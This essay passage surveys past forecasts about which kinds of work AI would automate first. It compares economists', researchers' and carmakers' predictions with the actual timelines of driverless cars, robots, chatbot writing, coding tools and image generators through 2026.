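In 2019, the economist Michael Webb approached the question by looking at what inventors were patenting, rather than starting from a theory of what is hard for machines. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) describes his approach as comparing the text of patents with descriptions of the tasks that make up each job. Webb did this by pairing verbs with nouns. If many AI patents describe ways to "diagnose disease", for example, a doctor's task of diagnosing patients gets a high score. He combined the scores for all the tasks in an occupation to measure how exposed it was to AI.

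Webb found that AI was aimed mainly at high-skill tasks, unlike earlier automation technologies, and that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. He thought AI might therefore reduce wage inequality, except at the very top. Schaal considers this prescient, given later evidence about generative AI. In one study he cites, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave people writing tasks from their own occupations, and those with access to ChatGPT finished sooner and produced better text.

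The match is looser than it first appears, because "high-skill" describes workers and covers much more than writing. A patent for a program that reads medical scans, for example, raises the score of a radiologist but has no bearing on essays or fiction. Webb's scores also gave no dates, so they could not show whether radiologists would be affected before lorry drivers. Schaal also reports that indices from before large language models have little relation to later ones, which suggests that the older ones often picked out different jobs.

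In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen discussed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just announced and that was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. Branwen argued that such models gained new abilities as they grew, without any new theory of intelligence, and would probably continue to do so. This removed the obstacle that Pinker had described, because a model that became good enough at predicting text would learn facts such as that heads travel with their owners, without anyone having to write them down for it. Later models supported Branwen's main claim that scale would bring large gains. But the essay was about what drives progress, and it didn't predict that writing would be automated before driving or housework.

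Daniel Kokotajlo came closer to giving an order in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story published in August 2021. The story centres on language models and chatbots, and robots play little part. He imagined that by 2022 companies would be training models to hold conversations, and that people would enjoy the chatbots but find them erratic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. He expected AI to match expert players in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already beating most of its human opponents in an online league in 2022.

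Branwen and Kokotajlo had an advantage over the older writers, because GPT-3 was already producing fluent paragraphs when they wrote. Simon, Moravec and Pinker had to judge the difficulty of language from programs that followed hand-written rules. Branwen and Kokotajlo still had to forecast when machine writing would become a working product and when it would be widely used. Kokotajlo was about right on the date of a working product.

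## Why did forecasters put writing, coding and creative work last?

Most forecasters who took a position on creative work expected machines to master it late, and Pinker and Moravec expected much the same of conversation. Language and art seemed far off because programmers could not write rules for such work, language seemed to need a complete human mind, and people themselves find it hard to write novels or symphonies. Driving seemed close because cars were already driving themselves in demonstrations and companies were naming the year they would sell them.

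### Computers could do only what programmers could write down

Autor, Levy and Murnane based their 2003 theory of routine work on an account of what any computer does. Autor and colleagues began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns that a designer had punched into cards. One surviving silk portrait of Jacquard took more than 10,000 cards. Modern computers are vastly faster, but they too follow stored instructions that fix in advance what to do in each case. From there the argument has three steps:

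1. A computer can do a task only if a programmer writes instructions for it.
2. A programmer can write the instructions only if people can state the rules they follow when they do the task themselves.
3. People can't state the rules for many tasks, so computers can't do those tasks.

The claim about unstated rules comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His examples included driving a car and understanding a poem. Autor later called the problem Polanyi's paradox.

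This argument did not imply that physical work would be automated first. Autor and colleagues classed truck driving and legal writing as equally nonroutine. They expected computers to make lawyers more productive, for instance by improving searches of the legal literature, but to have little effect on truck drivers. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane concluded that people who were good at solving problems without rules and at complex communication would have the best prospects. Writing was therefore an excellent skill to learn, although driving was supposed to be just as hard to automate. Their example was a bakery driver turning left across oncoming traffic. In a passage quoted in Susskind (2017), *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replace him.

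The theory fitted the evidence well. Autor and colleagues found that from the 1970s American workers did less routine work and more analysis and communication, and that the shift was concentrated in the industries that took up computers fastest. They found no clear link of this kind for the 1960s, before computers were common. They also knew about neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, but noted that these had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Language programs of the day still had trouble with idioms and metaphors. Autor and colleagues wrote that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present". Later accounts sometimes dropped that qualification. MIT News headlined its article on the 2004 book *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*.

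Step 2 is wrong because a program doesn't need people's rules if it can find its own in examples. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used the example of recognising a chair. A programmer might specify legs, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no back or no legs, and if she drops those requirements, the program will accept tables as chairs. A program that learns from labelled pictures doesn't need a list of required features.

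Machine learning only partly solved driving, one of the economists' main examples. In October 2005 Stanford University's car Stanley won a 132-mile desert race run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Its engineers had a person drive over safe ground while the car's sensors recorded what such ground looked like, so nobody had to define "drivable". But in 2014 Autor compared Google's car to "a train running on invisible tracks", because it relied on maps in which people had marked the position of every road, sign and signal. If it met an unexpected detour, or a police officer directing traffic, it signalled its human operator to take over.

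AI made more progress with language because people had already written billions of examples, and a model can learn to predict the next word without anyone stating the rules of good prose.

Economists disagreed about what this meant for the theory. Autor thought that learning programs recover the rules people follow without knowing it, so driving had turned out to be more routine than anyone realised. Susskind replied that a machine's rules needn't resemble a person's. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million moves a second, far more than any grandmaster could. Susskind's account is stronger because it still works when nobody can tell which rules a neural network has learned. He proposed asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that some set of rules would let a machine do it, wherever the rules come from. This test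 is more accurate than the old one but much less useful for forecasting, because forecasters usually can't tell that a task is routinisable until a machine does it.

By 2024 Autor had reversed the theory. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes, he wrote that earlier computers excelled at routine procedures and failed at tasks requiring tacit knowledge, and that AI's capabilities are "precisely the inverse". In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he included legal documents and software among the expert work that AI could open to more people. But "precisely the inverse" slightly overstates the change. Ten years earlier, his own examples of tacit skill had been developing a hypothesis and organising a closet, and no robot on sale in 2024 could organise a closet. Tacit knowledge stopped being a barrier mainly where AI had many recorded examples to learn from. Brundage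 had suggested in 2015 that training data might be a critical variable, and that some kinds of work might have much more of it than others.

### Language seemed to need a complete mind

Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require a machine that can do everything a human mind can do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reported that many researchers considered common sense and language understanding AI-complete. He thought that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult would in all likelihood have already built one with general human-level intelligence, or be very close to doing so.

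There is a strong case that a machine would have to understand most of what people know to understand everything they say, because people can put almost any problem into words. For example, to understand the email "Don't chase Priya for the invoice until she's back from the funeral" as a colleague would, a reader has to know something about grief, who answers to whom in an office, and why a late payment can wait.

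A forecaster who accepted this had good reason to put writing last. If good writing requires an adult's understanding, and that understanding comes only with general intelligence, then machines will write good essays only when they can do nearly everything else.

Fluent machine writing then arrived in 2022 without general intelligence. One could conclude that Bostrom was wrong to think that machines that understood language would be a very short step from general ability. More than two years after ChatGPT's release, Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, observed in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that AI systems still did very poorly at robotics and remote office work. However, models that wrote prose could also program and do mathematics, which is roughly the breadth Bostrom's view would predict.

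It is more plausible that AI learned to write without an adult's understanding. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The prose was good enough that the lawyers filed it, but a person who could write it would know that a precedent has to exist. On this reading, Bostrom's claim about understanding is untested, and the mistake was to assume that useful writing requires such understanding.

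If we can always defend Bostrom by saying that a machine doesn't really understand language because it fails at something else, no machine could ever prove him wrong. The term "AI-complete" imitates a term from mathematics, where calling a problem complete requires a proof that a solution to it could be converted into solutions to the other problems in its class. Nobody seems to have produced such a proof for language. In 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, published Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argued that patterns of competence in AI differ radically from those in people. If so, a machine can have only some of the abilities that nearly always occur together in an adult.

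### People judged difficulty by their own

Chess once seemed to require general intelligence too. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He also guessed that programs would eventually write beautiful music, but not soon, because they would first need emotions as complex as ours.

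Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. By then the composer David Cope had a program that imitated Bach and Chopin well enough to fool some trained musicians, which troubled Hofstadter a good deal. The program had no emotions, so its success is evidence against the guess that composing music requires them. It doesn't refute the guess entirely, because imitating Chopin is easier than being the first to write like him.

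Hofstadter based his guesses on a worked-out theory of the mind. Many people reached similar conclusions more simply, by assuming that the harder and more prestigious a skill is among humans, the harder it would be for a machine. Most adults can learn to drive in a few months and very few can compose a symphony, so people who reasoned this way expected cars to drive themselves long before computers could compose. Of the five arguments, only this one implies on its own that machines would master physical tasks first.

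The measure works well for people. Someone who can draft a legal brief can usually learn to drive a van, while most van drivers would need years of study to draft the brief. Forecasters wrongly, if understandably, assumed that machines start with the same abilities as people and would learn tasks in the same order, and Moravec's account of evolution explains why machines start differently.

People kept judging this way even after Deep Blue's victory. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a complaint that may explain why. "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore," he said. Once a machine can play chess, people decide that chess was only calculation, and only the skills machines haven't learned yet still look like signs of real intelligence. In 2015 those skills included writing and painting.

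### Forecasters extended what already worked

Driving had a record of visible progress that forecasters could extend, but writing had no such trend. In DARPA's first desert race, in March 2004, the best vehicle covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished the next race, in 2005, and in 2007 six completed a course through a mock town with other traffic. From about 2012, programs also became much better at recognising objects in pictures, which driverless cars need to do. Anyone who extended these trends would have expected driverless cars by about 2020.

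Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, summarised the state of the field for the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2016. His table of what machine learning could do listed examples such as detecting a face in a photograph, estimating from a loan application whether the applicant would repay, and locating other cars from a car's sensor data. Ng also gave a rule of thumb, which Susskind quotes, that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the future.

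Susskind points out that Ng's one-second test is nearly the opposite of the economists' specification argument, because people often can't explain what they do in under a second. Spotting a cyclist was hard to automate by the economists' test but easy by Ng's, while writing an essay was hard by both. By 2016, a reader who knew both tests could easily conclude that driving would be automated soon and writing wouldn't.

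Erdil uses Ng's table to show how badly such lists age. It omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out in 2025. Erdil's point about the table is fair, but it is slightly unfair to Ng. He did include translation and speech recognition, though not open-ended writing, and his article described what AI could do "right now" rather than forecasting what it would do later.

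Erdil makes the same criticism of *Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. The book described recent AI as an advance in statistics that would make prediction cheap, and Erdil thinks generative AI overturned that view. But language models work by predicting the next word, so the economists were right about the mechanism. It was much harder to see that cheap prediction would produce essays and computer programs as well as better estimates of who will repay a loan.

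Forecasters can make this error even when their arithmetic is correct. Erdil's example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of the total. Cutting the cost of that work by 15% raises its productivity by 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%. The calculation keeps the 20% fixed for a decade, but a 2016 list of tasks that AI could affect would have left out programming. Erdil also counts the specification argument, including Frey and Osborne's use of it in 2013, as extrapolation because it assumed that future programs would work like existing ones.

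He concludes that extrapolation is often reliable for tasks AI can already do at a minimal level, and unreliable for tasks it can't do at all. This explains why forecasters failed to predict machine writing, but not why they were wrong about cars. Cars could already drive themselves in a limited way in 2007, so extrapolation should have been reliable for them.

To estimate what AI needs to learn a task it can't yet do, Erdil would start with the resources the brain uses. A brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds, so 10^24 operations of training should be enough for any mental task. Developers passed that figure in about 2023. But the same brain learns both to drive and to write, so this estimate doesn't predict which AI will learn first. To predict the order, Erdil also has to consider how much data machines have for each task and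 how well evolution prepared people for it.

### Carmakers named dates

Companies working on driverless cars went well beyond what their engineers had shown, and many published dates.

| When | Who | Promise or aim | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project | His eleven-year-old son would never need a driving licence | About 2019 |
| August 2016 | Ford | A car without a steering wheel, in commercial ride services | 2021 |
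| October 2016 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in large numbers in big cities | 2019 |
| April 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 |

All five dates passed without the promised result. It was still sensible to take the early ones seriously, because companies know more about their own technology than outsiders do, and these companies and their rivals were spending heavily. In 2017 Intel agreed to pay about $15 billion for Mobileye, which makes cameras and software for cars, and Ford committed $1 billion to a start-up called Argo AI. A company risking that much money has a reason to check its engineers' estimates, and the spending should speed up the work.

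A company's published date for driverless cars may not be its honest best guess, as the argument assumes it is. An early date helps a company attract investors and engineers, and missing it four years later does the company little harm. The dates also weren't independent, because once Ford had said 2021, General Motors would have struggled to tell its shareholders 2030.

Spending also narrowed the gap between a good demonstration and a safe product less than expected. Brundage had warned in 2015 that a system might outperform people in almost every case but fail catastrophically in the rest, in ways no human would, and that companies afraid of lawsuits would then avoid it. A car that makes ninety-nine out of a hundred left turns safely is impressive in a video, but it still needs a driver on the road.

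A newspaper reader in 2017 could find a predicted year for driverless taxis but not for machine-written essays, and might reasonably have assumed that the taxis were closer. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their driverless-car company, in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Which arguments were reasonable at the time?

The specification argument was the most reasonable of the five. In 2003 it fitted decades of employment data, and Autor and colleagues said that it described the technology of the day. It was much weaker after 2012, when programs that learned from examples began to recognise objects well. As Autor pointed out in 2014, though, computer scientists disagreed about how far such learning would go. But he was too slow to revise his examples. In 2015 he wrote that a machine could not readily identify a bird's species from a fleeting glimpse, and Susskind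 notes that an app that could do this came out later that year.

Bostrom's claim about language was reasonable as a claim about understanding, but it was not good evidence that writing would come late. In the 1990s, Loebner Prize judges had already mistaken a program with no understanding for a person. Hofstadter's guess about chess was doubtful even in 1979, because a program with no general intelligence had won a game against David Levy, an international master, the year before.

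It was sensible to extrapolate from the systems of 2016 when forecasting 2018, but this was a poor way to forecast 2025. The carmakers' target dates for driverless cars deserved some weight in 2016, when none had yet passed. By April 2019, when Musk promised a million robotaxis, the coast-to-coast self-driving trip he had promised earlier was more than a year overdue, so the new promise deserved very little weight.

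## In what order did the capabilities arrive?

Cars drove themselves in demonstrations years before machines wrote good prose, and the public could hail a driverless taxi in one American city two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI writing, programming and image-making have overtaken driverless cars only in how widely they are used, though by that measure they are now far ahead. Housework robots fell behind earlier than driverless cars did, because the companies that built them struggled to turn a good demonstration into a machine that works without human help.

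### Driving

DARPA's 2007 race through a mock town is the best candidate for the first demonstration of driving. According to DARPA (2014), the vehicles had to merge, overtake, park and cross junctions while following California's driving rules. DARPA also calls it the first time driverless vehicles had dealt with both human drivers and each other in an urban setting.

Driving in a real town is harder than driving in a mock one. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in a small Google car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Waymo (2020), the company that grew out of Google's car project, calls this the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads.

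Waymo turned the demonstration into a product gradually. In the summer of 2019 it began carrying a few hundred chosen customers around suburban Phoenix without a safety driver, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). These riders had to sign nondisclosure agreements. On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened the driverless service to its ordinary customers, and it let new ones join over the following weeks.

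The service then grew slowly for several years and quickly after that. Waymo reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) reported that it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026. In November 2026, dpa-AFX's *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (2026) reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

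These cars have nobody at the wheel, but people still help them from a distance. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the state regulator's data for July to September 2026. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times that quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. In September they gave about 51,000 rides a day in California, or roughly one for every 770 residents.

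Comparing the cars' safety with that of human drivers is hard, because companies have had to report minor scrapes that most people would never report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, removed duplicates from the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

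Waymo's own figures are more favourable. It counts 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in the result, but other researchers can check the crash reports behind it. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the IIHS data end before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in 2025.

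The cars have since had serious trouble on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three robotaxis had driven into a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over the same problem. After the ban, it also suspended freeway service in other states, but its cars still run on ordinary streets in California, including more than 1,000 in Los Angeles, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

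Driverless cars are a working product in these cities but still account for a tiny share of driving. In the IIHS study, people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places and years in which Waymo drove 50 million, so Waymo accounted for roughly one mile in 4,400. Most of the automation available in new cars is weaker and needs a driver to stay alert and ready to take over.

Driverless trucks are several years behind driverless taxis. In October 2016 a truck belonging to Otto, a start-up owned by Uber, carried beer along about 120 miles of Colorado freeway while its driver sat in the back. The American company Aurora did not start a commercial driverless service in Texas until May 2025, and within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at a truck maker's request. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed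 start-ups and reports that Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026.

Aurora was by then carrying freight for large hauliers with nobody behind the wheel, and expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. One obstacle had been a federal rule that truck drivers must set out warning triangles when they stop on the hard shoulder, which an empty cab can't do. In 2026 regulators granted an exemption allowing flashing beacons instead. Aurora's chief executive is Chris Urmson, who made the failed 2015 prediction about his son's driving licence. He expects tens of thousands of trucks by 2030. The company took in $3 million and lost $234 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

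### Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

General Motors put the first industrial robot arm to work in 1961, and the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024. Physical work came first by decades if every robot counts as AI, but most of these arms only repeat fixed movements, and forecasters who discussed AI and physical work usually meant something more adaptable.

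A warehouse robot that picks goods from a mixed bin has to handle unfamiliar objects. The winning robot at Amazon's 2015 contest picked ten of twelve requested items from a shelf. By January 2020 the start-up Covariant had an arm sorting electrical goods in a working warehouse near Berlin, so this skill became a product at about the same time as driverless taxis. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, but most of these robots carry shelves or parcels across the floor, while people handle individual items.

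Laundry shows how long the next step can take. In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a robot a pile of fifty towels it had never seen, and it folded them all, taking about 25 minutes for each. In 2024 Physical Intelligence, a Californian start-up, showed a robot emptying a dryer and folding the mixed clothes inside, which is much harder because a crumpled shirt can take almost any shape. This much better demonstration came fourteen years after the first, and households could not buy either robot.

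In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for housework. When Neo can't do a chore, the owner can let a 1X employee operate it remotely. That may be a sensible way to collect training data, but it means that a finished chore isn't evidence that Neo can do the chore on its own.

The same caution applies to staged events. At a Tesla show in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests, but people were controlling them for at least part of the evening. Paid work by humanoids has been much narrower. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia since 2024. Figure, another robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over eleven months. Both jobs repeat one movement in a place engineers could arrange to suit the robot.

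Robot vacuum cleaners are the main exception in the home. The company iRobot has sold them since 2002, and it and its rivals have put them in tens of millions of homes. They don't have to pick anything up, which is the hard part of housework for a robot.

### Writing

OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was arguably the first model to write fluently on almost any subject. That September the *Guardian* published an opinion article that its editors had assembled from the best parts of eight GPT-3 drafts. An earlier model, GPT-2, had produced a coherent news story about unicorns in 2019, but OpenAI needed ten attempts to get it.

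The date of the working product is less clear. OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and several start-ups sold advertising copy written with it. The public had no convenient way to have a machine write a letter or explain a contract until 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone with a browser in most countries could use.

AI writing spread far faster than driverless taxis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. That figure covers more than writing, but chatbots accounted for much of the use. In October 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

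Machine translation came into wide use even earlier. Google announced in 2016 that more than 500 million people used its translation service, when no company yet offered the public driverless rides. Forecasters who treated writing as a single, distant skill overlooked translation, a part of writing that people already used AI for every day.

### Programming

GitHub, a Microsoft company that stores programmers' code, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later. Copilot suggests the next few lines of code based on what a programmer has typed. In OpenAI's own test, an early version of the model behind it solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

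Coding agents do more of the job than simpler AI tools. A programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a preview of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Programmers had adopted the simpler tools well before then. In the 2024 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 62% of respondents used AI tools in their work, up from 44% the year before.

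Google stated in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, and Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged, or accepted into its software, in May 2026. Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell coding tools. The figures also measure the amount of code, which is a poor guide to the amount of work. Suppose an engineer spends a morning deciding what a payment system should do when a card expires, and an agent then writes 80% of the code for it. The engineer may still have done most of the thinking. Still, the figures are evidence that two large employers of programmers use AI very heavily for coding.

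### Images and music

In 2018 Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500, but the program that made it produced only blurry imitations of old portraits and couldn't follow a request. OpenAI first showed pictures made from written descriptions in January 2021, with the original DALL·E. It began selling DALL·E 2 to people on its waiting list in July 2022 and removed the list in September. Image generators were widely used by 2025, when OpenAI added a better one to ChatGPT and more than 130 million people made pictures with it in about a week.

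Music was the first creative skill covered here to be demonstrated. In the 1990s David Cope's program imitated Bach and Chopin, though it produced scores for people to play. In April 2020 OpenAI's Jukebox generated recordings with singing, but they sounded muffled, and each minute of music took about nine hours to compute. Suno and Udio, services that turn a typed request into a finished song, reached the public in late 2023 and early 2024.

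The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, about a third of all new uploads. Those songs made up only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer believed that most of that listening came from fraudsters using automated accounts to collect royalties.

### Routine work came early, as nearly everyone expected

Forecasters were right about routine clerical work and narrow prediction. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T began using speech recognition to handle calls that operators had connected, such as collect calls. The same year, the software firm HNC released Falcon, which used a neural network to spot suspicious credit card payments. By 1998 Amazon was recommending products based on customers' past purchases, and in 2015 Netflix estimated that its recommendations accounted for about 80% of the hours people watched.

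Each of these systems had a narrow task and many past examples with known outcomes, such as card payments that had turned out to be fraudulent. The systems drew less attention than driverless cars, and most customers probably never thought of them as AI.

### The dates side by side

For each family, the table gives the earliest event that fits each of the three dates reasonably well.

| Family | First demonstration | Working product | Wide use |
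|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2007, mock-town race (DARPA); 2015, public road (Waymo) | October 2020, taxis in Phoenix (Waymo); May 2025, trucks (Aurora) | Not reached; over 500,000 taxi rides a week in November 2026 (dpa-AFX) |
| Handling objects and moving about | 2010, folding unfamiliar towels (Berkeley) | By January 2020, warehouse picking (Covariant); no sign of general housework without human help by late 2025 | Fixed factory arms and vacuum cleaners only (International Federation of Robotics, iRobot) |
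| Routine clerical work and narrow prediction | Before 1992 | 1992, call handling and fraud detection (AT&T, HNC) | By 2015 at the latest (Netflix) |
| Writing and conversation | May 2020, GPT-3 (OpenAI) | November 2022, ChatGPT (OpenAI) | August 2024, for generative AI as a whole (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
| Programming | June 2021, Copilot preview (GitHub) | June 2022, Copilot on sale (GitHub) | 2024, 62% of programmers surveyed (Stack Overflow) |
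| Images and music | 1990s, music in known styles (Cope); January 2021, pictures from descriptions (OpenAI) | July 2022, pictures (OpenAI); late 2023, songs (Suno) | 2025, pictures (OpenAI); songs not reached, by listening (Deezer) |

A few of these choices are debatable. For example, Copilot's preview was already useful to many programmers, so by a looser standard it could count as a product in 2021. Driving would still come before programming, because Waymo had opened to the public in autumn 2020.

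### When did the order reverse?

The two kinds of physical work give different answers when compared with writing.

| | Driving or writing first? | General housework or writing first? |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Driving, by 13 years | Housework, by 10 years |
| Working product | Driving, by almost 26 months | Writing |
| Wide use | Writing | Writing |

Driving stayed ahead of writing on two of the three dates, and housework on only one. The results are the same for programming and pictures as for writing. Copilot went on sale 20 months after Waymo opened its service in Phoenix, and DALL·E 2 followed a month later.

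The first row depends on setting a similar standard for both skills. If the seven-minute conversations of the Loebner Prize count as a demonstration of language, that skill dates to the early 1990s. German and American researchers had cars steering themselves along motorways by 1995, with a person ready to take over. If the machine must complete a task of ordinary difficulty alone, driving came first, even if it is dated to Mahan's ride in 2015 instead of the race in 2007. Music is the only creative skill that reached this stage before driving, through Cope's work.

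Driving has only a narrow lead in the second row. Waymo's first public service, in Phoenix, covered an area not much larger than the city of San Francisco, with wide roads and little rain, while ChatGPT was available across most of the world within days. A Londoner could use a machine to write in 2022 but was still waiting for Waymo in November 2026. Driving also comes first if services for selected customers count, because Waymo had been carrying such customers since 2019 and OpenAI gave developers access in June 2020. Writing comes first only if that access, for selected business customers, is compared with Waymo's public opening in Phoenix four months later.

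AI writing came into wide use before driverless cars under almost any definition of "wide use". Hundreds of millions of people write with a chatbot every week, while driverless taxis give about half a million rides a week. Waymo's costs and permits may explain some of the gap, since Waymo, unlike ChatGPT, needs more cars to serve many more people.

Altman announced the reversal in April 2022, before it had happened in the sense that is now clearest, which is how widely people use the products. Neither driverless taxis nor image generators were in wide use then, and driving was ahead as a product. But he predicted well where things were heading.

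He was less accurate about the full sequence. A complete reversal would put creative work first, then cognitive work, then physical labour. Copilot, a programming tool, became generally available in 2022, and DALL·E 2 and ChatGPT followed within about five months. Creative and cognitive capabilities therefore arrived at about the same time, while adaptable physical work, which had been expected first, came last.

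Routine office work doesn't fit the reversed order either. It is cognitive work, and it came first by every date. A person who believed in 2012 that machines would take over clerical processing, then driving, then writing was wrong only about wide use, which writing reached before driving.

### Fluent text and expert writing

One objection is that ChatGPT's release marks the arrival of fluent text, which may be far from expert writing. If AI driving counts only once it is as safe as a competent human's, perhaps AI writing should have to match a competent professional's.

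Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small test of this. A researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5, then one of Anthropic's best models, the data for an article that had already appeared in the institute's newsletter and asked it to write the article. The first draft left out some survey questions and all the graphs, and it explained one surprising result with claims the data didn't support. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the draft had graphs and links but still contained so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again.

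Two other tasks went no better. Claude Code built a working web page for one of Epoch's economic models, but many of the model's predictions came out wrong. The researcher then asked programs to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, a dull job that takes a person about two hours. One program struggled to copy and paste, and another moved the text but made up the footnotes.

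This is one researcher's judgement of three tasks in February 2026, after spending less than an hour on each, and developers have since released stronger models. The researcher gave AI an even chance of writing such an article satisfactorily by about the end of 2028. Other evidence from the same period was more favourable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched experts on a test that the company built from realistic professional tasks. Epoch AI's explanation for the difference is that test questions come with everything needed to answer them.

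Email is a good example of how chatbots lack context in ordinary work. A chatbot can write a polite reply in seconds, but Epoch AI points out that it usually doesn't have the information a colleague would have, such as whether the recipient wants the job on offer, what the two people agreed in a corridor, or when either of them is free. Writing is the easy part of the task, so people tell the chatbot what to say and let it do the wording.

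The way people use ChatGPT is consistent with this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that writing was the most common use at work, and that about two thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied. Companies also let chatbots answer customers unsupervised, but with mixed results. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, announced in 2024 that its chatbot was handling two thirds of customer conversations, but in 2025 it began hiring people for that work again because quality had suffered.

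If the standard is doing the whole job with no person checking the result, driving had arrived in a few cities by 2024, while expert writing had not arrived anywhere. A Waymo car takes a passenger across Phoenix without anyone at the wheel, and crashes less often than a human driver would. It needs occasional remote help and can't yet be trusted near freeway construction, but the passenger doesn't have to correct its steering. Nobody has comparable evidence that a machine can write professional articles or legal briefs with fewer errors than professionals do.

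The objection therefore refutes the claim that machines could replace expert writers before they could replace drivers. A more modest claim about assistance still holds, because a tool can be widely used long before it can work alone. AI that helps people with ordinary writing, programming and pictures was in wide use by 2025, while driverless travel and general-purpose housework robots still weren't at the end of 2026.

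## How well did AI researchers predict the order, task by task?

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do tasks including folding laundry, driving trucks, writing school essays, writing computer code and doing advanced mathematics, so their predicted order can be compared with what happened. The researchers did not clearly expect physical tasks to come first. Across ten of the tasks, they put roughly half of the pairs in the right order, about as well as chance. Nearly all of their mistakes came from expecting laundry too early and mathematics too late.

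### Thirty-two tasks and two ways of asking

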